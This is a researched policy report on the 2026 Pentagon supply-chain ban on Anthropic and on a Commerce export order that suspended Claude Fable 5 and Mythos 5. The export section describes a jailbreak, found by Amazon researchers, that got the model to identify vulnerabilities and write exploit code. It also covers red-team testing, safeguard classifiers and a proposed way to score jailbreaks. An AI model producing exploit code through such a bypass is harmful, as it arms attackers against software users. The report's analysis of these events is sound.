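In early 2026 the US government used two supplier laws against Anthropic, an American company, after a disagreement over what the military could do with the company's Claude models. Supplier laws control what a government buys, whereas investment screening controls who may own an AI developer.

### The two statutes

Congress passed 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry would let someone slip malicious or counterfeit components into military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave other agencies a similar power under 41 U.S.C. 4713.

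| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | The head of any agency |
| Technology | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or military command | Information technology generally |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
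| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | The department must explain its decision to committees of Congress | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond first, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |

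The 2010 law also bars court review if the government limits disclosure of its decision, though Lawfare, a site on national security law, argued that Anthropic had several ways to overcome this bar. The government later put its whole file on the public docket.

Both laws let the department keep a supplier out of subcontracts as well as direct contracts. The department could therefore bar a radar manufacturer from building an excluded company's software into a military radar. Neither law lets the Defense Secretary control what the manufacturer buys for its civilian business.

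### From contract talks to a ban

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

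That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

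On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government.

He also mentioned an alternative, the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. Hegseth warned that the department might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

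The department did not carry out this threat, so no court has ruled on whether the Act allows it. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. If the order had been for a retrained model, Anthropic could also have said that it did not sell one.

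Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company did not get the full determination under the 2018 law until 19 March. By then it had sued in two courts, because the department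 had invoked both laws and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 one.

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the President's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation under the 2010 law with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims.

Lin first asked whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the ban, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. Lin relied largely on the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But the two restrictions had been in the Pentagon's terms for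 two years, while officials praised Claude and raised no supply-chain concern.

Lin then considered whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon installs it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version first. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if asked, and that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse it from asking.

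The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of model updates, and by the summer the government was arguing that a future version could be "poisoned". Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version, so it had time to hear from the company.

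Finally, she held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and said a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining ground was that it did not trust the company. On procedure, she found that the department had never explained which less intrusive measures it had considered, and that its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

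Lin thought the government's other actions contradicted its stated fear. The government had threatened to declare Anthropic essential, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model. But she did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and it remained free to end its contracts and choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the other case, by contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while they considered the case. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges acknowledged that the case raised novel and difficult questions. But they gave more weight to interference with military procurement during a war than to what they called a "relatively contained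 risk of financial harm" to one company.

On 25 September the same panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They relied on three facts:

- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain things.
- These restrictions had prevented Claude from carrying out requests from government users more than once.
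- The two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas, so the department could not be sure how Claude would perform.

The majority also had to decide whether this conduct fell within the law's definition of supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, describes the majority's reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse some requests controls how the product works and denies the customer a use of it, even without bad intent.

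The panel also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about the definition. According to CCIA, she relied on the text and legislative history to conclude that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system. Her reading fits a common rule of interpretation, under which a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. In the 2018 law, "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions and extracting data.

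She also objected that if manipulation includes any control over how a product works, a contractor that can enforce its licence terms is certain to manipulate the product. The department could then exclude the contractor whenever officials found those terms unreasonable. A cloud company that suspends accounts for sending malware, or a mapping company whose software blocks bulk copying, could meet the same definition.

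#### Can both rulings be right?

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the two courts reviewed different actions under different laws. The law before Lin covers risks from "an adversary", while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers risks from "any person", a term that more easily includes a domestic company. Lin was also considering a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, whereas the D.C. Circuit was considering an exclusion from one department's supply chain.

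The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. The government's main example of Claude refusing a task came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The record before her also showed that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, that the company took no further action, and that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. The appeals court treated the same kind of incident as a good reason for doubt.

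Lin and the appeals court also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government would not have imposed the ban without Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court thought the reason was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term.

### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues in the petition that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

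By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch.

The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records no settlement. It listed the D.C. case as ongoing in mid-November.

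### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The government's best argument is that a military that depends on Claude in its planning software needs to know the software will work in an emergency. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If a commander has to call a company before acting, the company has some control over the operation, however good its reasons for the limits.

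Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, and filed a brief for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that it can supply a critical system and still control its lawful uses. A democratic argument for his position is that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide which military operations are legal, and voters can't remove Amodei.

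These are good reasons not to buy Claude, and Anthropic accepted that. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Courthouse News reported that, at the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the less intrusive solution was for the Pentagon to stop acquiring new versions if it didn't trust its own tests. The government replied that ordinary procurement rules would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But the risk memo did not mention that problem, and Lin noted that existing rules restrict subcontracts with banned companies.

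Anthropic's best argument is that Congress wrote these laws to catch saboteurs, and the government used them to punish a usage policy the company had stated openly. Anthropic put its restrictions in the contract and argued about them for months, whereas a saboteur would have hidden them. In the military version of Claude, the limits on weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

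The strongest reply is that a refusal during an operation does the same damage whether or not the developer intended harm. This applies to the restrictions that developers train into models, which a customer cannot inspect line by line. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the argument does not explain why only Anthropic would be a risk. The Pentagon had a good case for choosing another supplier but a much weaker one for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

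### What changed in practice

Federal agencies began cutting off Anthropic's models before any court could act. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for the government, suspended the models, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The State Department, the Treasury and several others followed within days. Most of these agencies had no role in military operations, and Lin's injunction later let them use Claude again.

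The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. According to the Clearinghouse summary, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost any federal contracts. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos.

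For contractors, the scope of the ban shrank once government lawyers had to defend it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists what they told the court about the 2010 law. The table applies those statements to a company that makes military radars:

| The company's use of Claude | Hegseth's post of 27 February | The government's position in court |
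|---|---|---|
| Builds it into a military radar, with Anthropic as a formal subcontractor | Banned | Banned |
| Uses it under an ordinary licence to write the radar's software | Banned | Allowed, unless the Pentagon separately objects |
| Uses it on a contract with a civilian agency | Banned | Allowed |
| Uses it for private customers | Banned | Allowed |

The exclusion under the 2018 law has stayed in force throughout and also covers Pentagon contractors. It is less clear whether the exclusion allows the second use in the table, because the government made these statements about the 2010 law. A cautious contractor would probably avoid Claude for all Pentagon work.

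More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, though by then the injunction was protecting the company.

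There is less evidence about the terms that rival laboratories accepted. The January memo applied to every supplier of AI services, and *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints". OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the ban. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly negotiated "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

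### A supplier law as AI governance

These measures governed what an AI developer does by penalizing it for the rules it set for its own model. By the four tests, they were binding, and they changed the conduct of agencies and contractors within hours. They addressed the risk of depending on a supplier that might refuse. Anthropic could contest them more fully than any other company had contested an AI measure under these laws, with published evidence, proceedings in two courts and a dissent, but only after the ban had taken effect.

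Anthropic kept its two limits despite the pressure, but it had already dropped most of its other restrictions in the negotiations, and the Pentagon no longer has to accept the two that remained. Military users will therefore tend to work with models from developers that agreed to all lawful uses, even if Claude's restrictions still apply elsewhere. The limits depended on one company's contract, whereas a new law on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance would bind every supplier.

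The ruling also makes it riskier for other developers to insist on limits. Before 2026, a company that refused a military use could expect to lose the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it could also be excluded from other companies' Pentagon work and officially labelled a security risk. A developer with little defence business might accept that, but one that sells mainly through defence contractors probably could not. If the full court rehears the case and adopts Henderson's reading, the government would need evidence of hostile or deceptive conduct to use the 2018 law this way.

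## June 2026: a US export control order halts two AI models

In February 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude. In June, while lawsuits over the resulting ban were still pending, the Commerce Department used export controls against the company because it thought the limits on a new Claude model were too easy to get around. The department had never before used export controls to restrict access to a frontier model. The public could not use the new Claude model for 18 days.

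### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with more safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the response if a task looks dangerous.

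Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who slipped past them would usually get help only with something harmless. The company expected people to find some jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

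Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters impose a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

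The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the US, because US law treats some disclosures to them as deemed exports. It therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees without green cards. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

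A nationality rule is poorly suited to this risk. If a bypass turns a chatbot into a hacking tool, an American criminal can use it as easily as a foreign spy, but the letter did not restrict Americans at home. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. A company that checked passports at sign-up could have obeyed the letter while every American customer could still exploit the same flaw.

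### Was the flaw serious?

The government did not publish its evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of its case, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused and that the export controls were a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust.

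Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, which described a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

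The result for Kimi is the hardest for the government to answer. Moonshot, a Chinese company, makes Kimi, so a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help without an American account. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the experts' letter gives some outside support.

A better argument for the order is that nobody could be sure on 12 June how far the bypass went. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Once officials heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards, they had good reason to want a pause while they checked. But that would justify a pause of only a few days, and Lutnick's letter set no test that Anthropic could pass to make the models available again.

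Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. In its statement on the order, the company repeated that blocking should follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

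### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes as removing the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

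The letter did not mention Fable 5, which produced some odd results:

| User | Licence needed from 12 June? | Licence needed from 26 June? |
|---|---|---|
| An American at home using Fable 5 | No, but Anthropic had switched it off | No, but still switched off |
| An American in Paris using Fable 5 | Yes, because of the destination | Yes |
| A Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic, using Mythos 5 | Yes | No |
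| The same Canadian using Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign employee of a listed US bank using Mythos 5 | Yes | No |
| A British government tester using either model | Yes | Yes |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could use the version with fewer safeguards but needed a licence for the version meant for the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department could impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lutnick did not define either condition.

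Anthropic described what it had agreed to in more detail:

- **Testing:** For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government partners get early access to both the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff to help with the tests.
- **Warnings:** Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and gives them its new safeguards to test.
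- **Resources:** It sets up teams for joint research and provides a significant amount of computing power.
- **Standards:** It works with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which inconveniences ordinary programmers. Anthropic says that testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers already thought this of the old safeguards on 12 June, it is hard to see why the order was necessary.

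Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a way to score jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same thing. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, when the two sides described the same finding with words like "narrow" and "cyber weapon".

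Judged by the four tests, the order was binding and changed a developer's conduct within hours. It also went further than earlier export controls on AI, which determined who received chips but not how models behaved. This time, the threat of a licence requirement led the developer to strengthen its safeguards and accept government testing. But no court or outside body reviewed the terms, and the main sanction for breaking them is another shutdown.

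### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two authorities, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by telling one company that it needs a licence. An expert cited in Dawn's report said the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for a particular export if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

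#### Is a model "technology"?

Model weights are the easiest part to bring under export controls, because BIS had already listed them under the AI Diffusion Rule. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves, an approach Mayer Brown's lawyers describe as new.

The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A note to the definition, which DTSA's *Technology Definitions* reproduces, lists "models" among the forms that technology can take, along with blueprints and diagrams. That word has been there since at least 1996, so it can't have referred to AI models like Claude. Lutnick also did not identify the controlled item that Fable 5 was supposedly necessary for.

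Rozenshtein suggests one answer, that a model's outputs could be technology. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be information necessary to develop that tool. This is plausible for some outputs, but most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled items. Even for the Amazon findings, Fable 5's output would be hard to call necessary when several older models could give the same one.

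The department might do better to call the model software. Section 744.22(b) covers any item under the regulations, including software, so the department would not need to fit a model into the definition of technology. This would not help with foreign nationals inside the US, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code, or with section 4817, which applies to technologies.

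#### Is using a model over a network an export?

When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. BIS's opinions on cloud services had treated this kind of use as generally not an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers also read the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, as a sign that BIS did not already have power over remote access.

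Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a foreign national's "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, the source code or the design. The essay compares this to giving a foreign employee a finished program, which the deemed export rule allows even though a skilled person could reverse-engineer some of its source code.

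The department's most promising reply is that access could gradually transfer the technology through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Harvard essay treats this as only a possibility, like reverse engineering. That seems too dismissive, since Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Distillation takes a huge number of questions, though, so it could justify limiting bulk access or banning certain customers, but hardly a licence requirement for one Canadian programmer.

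The order therefore had its strongest legal basis for foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights, but restricting them did the least to stop misuse. These engineers probably do receive technology, so the department could require licences for them. As Rozenshtein notes, this could also lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

#### A list of countries and a worldwide rule

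Section 744.22 names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds countries under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, also lists specific intelligence services, including Russia's GRU. It does not mention Canada, Japan or the UK.

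The rule does cover these intelligence services "wherever located", and a GRU officer could open an account from Lisbon under a false name. If a developer can't tell who its users are, every foreign account carries some risk. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the same officer could buy or steal an American's account. And if the possibility of a false name is enough to justify restricting all foreign accounts, BIS could extend almost any country-specific rule worldwide.

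The licensing procedure was also a poor fit. Under section 744.22, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence, and the applicant has to supply everything it knows about the military intelligence use or user. Anthropic would have had no such information about a Canadian team that builds software for lawyers.

#### Who identified the technology?

Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it could support a worldwide rule. But it limits the department to controlling technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the text on FindLaw. Subsection (a) sets out an interagency process, with public comment, for identifying emerging technologies. The statute places the power to inform a single company after that step.

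On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter containing twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed this process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability and whether the department had judged those models by the same standard.

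Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the process that BIS uses for licences (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments help decide licence applications, and BIS may well be free to send an ordinary letter without them. But his explanation does not address section 4817, which requires other departments to take part earlier, when the government decides which technologies count as emerging. The Commerce Department could argue that BIS had already named AI in its 2018 request for comments, though BIS never finished that exercise.

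Section 4817 contains another obstacle for the department, an exception for "informational materials." The Harvard essay describes the same protection in the President's emergency powers statute and says the export regulations have no equivalent, but the department became subject to the exception when it cited section 4817. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answers count as informational materials.

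Neither authority seems sufficient on its own. Section 744.22 allows an immediate order on any item but applies only to particular countries, while section 4817 can apply worldwide but only to technologies the government has identified. The department might still have won in court, since judges often defer to the government on national security. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the department's authority was at least plausible.

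BIS had a more conventional option. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that it could publish a control in its temporary class for unlisted items, which it used for satellite imagery software in 2020, so that every developer would know which capabilities cause concern. It had not done this by December. In its November rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips, BIS based the requirement on exports of the chips and did not claim that using a computer over a network is an export. This suggests BIS did not regard the June theory as settled.

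### The customer that sued

Anthropic never challenged the order in court. It had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation above $900 billion, and was already fighting the government in two other cases. Negotiation was also quicker, restoring both models in less than three weeks, whereas the company had waited almost four for its first injunction against the supply-chain ban.

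Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers with the help of Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

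Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds the argument that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies, so it made sense for Legion to argue that the department had gone beyond the Act altogether.

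The case ended without a ruling. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access. The same could happen to a future challenger, since the department can lift an order before a judge decides the legal questions and then impose a new one on the next model. A customer would need to get an injunction within days or show a lasting loss that a court could still compensate.

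### Foreign staff, customers and allies

The shutdown spared other companies from applying the order themselves. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans, its business customers would have had to work out which of their own staff could use it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that they would have had to account for indirect use too. For example, an employer might block a French engineer's Claude account while its sales software still passed her requests to the same model. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so the employer might not know this was happening.

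Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If other developers do the same, they could comply with a future order by cutting off only foreign nationals. Americans would then keep their access, and the government would face much less pressure at home to lift the restriction.

The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. It had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order cut off one of the bodies best able to judge how serious the bypass was. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. It also reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The European Commission warned that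 the controls should not be discriminatory, according to a trade press article reposted in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Lutnick led side meetings during the G7 summit that month on giving other countries more access to advanced models.

Japan's trade ministry had justified its cloud subsidies partly by the risk that a foreign service might stop, without naming a government that might cause this. The June order is an example of that risk. Foreign companies that had done nothing wrong lost access without notice, and got it back through talks between an American company and its own government. Lawyers at Spencer Fane now advise customers to cover sudden government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts and to have a second model ready.

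### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the order came. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, it gave the model only to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", and shared their names with the government. It said this was a short-term step taken at the government's request. In *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, Ruwitch and Simon (2026) write that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after the government had worked closely with the company.

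The public record contains no is-informed letter to OpenAI, and the executive order of 2 June had made pre-release testing voluntary, so the delay of about two weeks formally fails the first of the four tests. But OpenAI's main competitor had just lost its two best models in one evening, and Axios reported that OpenAI considered such reviews unsustainable. OpenAI probably would not have delayed the launch without the government's request. Outsiders cannot tell how much the export control order made that request harder to refuse. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced on 21 July.

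Some suspected that the order was another attempt to punish Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* raises the question of why the department singled out one developer, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to cut Anthropic off. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were concerned more broadly about models with strong hacking abilities. It does not explain why OpenAI got a quiet request and Anthropic a threat of prosecution, unless Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act first.

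### Export controls as a standing threat

Officials have openly said they expect the June order to influence other laboratories. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's process. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. A group of senators wrote to the department in August, and the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes the settlement as negotiated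 "outside of public view".

A threat like this could in some ways work better than a rule. Developers that don't know where the line is may show officials more than a published threshold would require, and BIS doesn't have to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous. But the uncertainty makes planning harder for everyone affected. Anthropic pointed out that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so if one is enough for a shutdown, the government could justify shutting down any leading model at any time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that governing access this way makes companies responsible for vetting and monitoring their users, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

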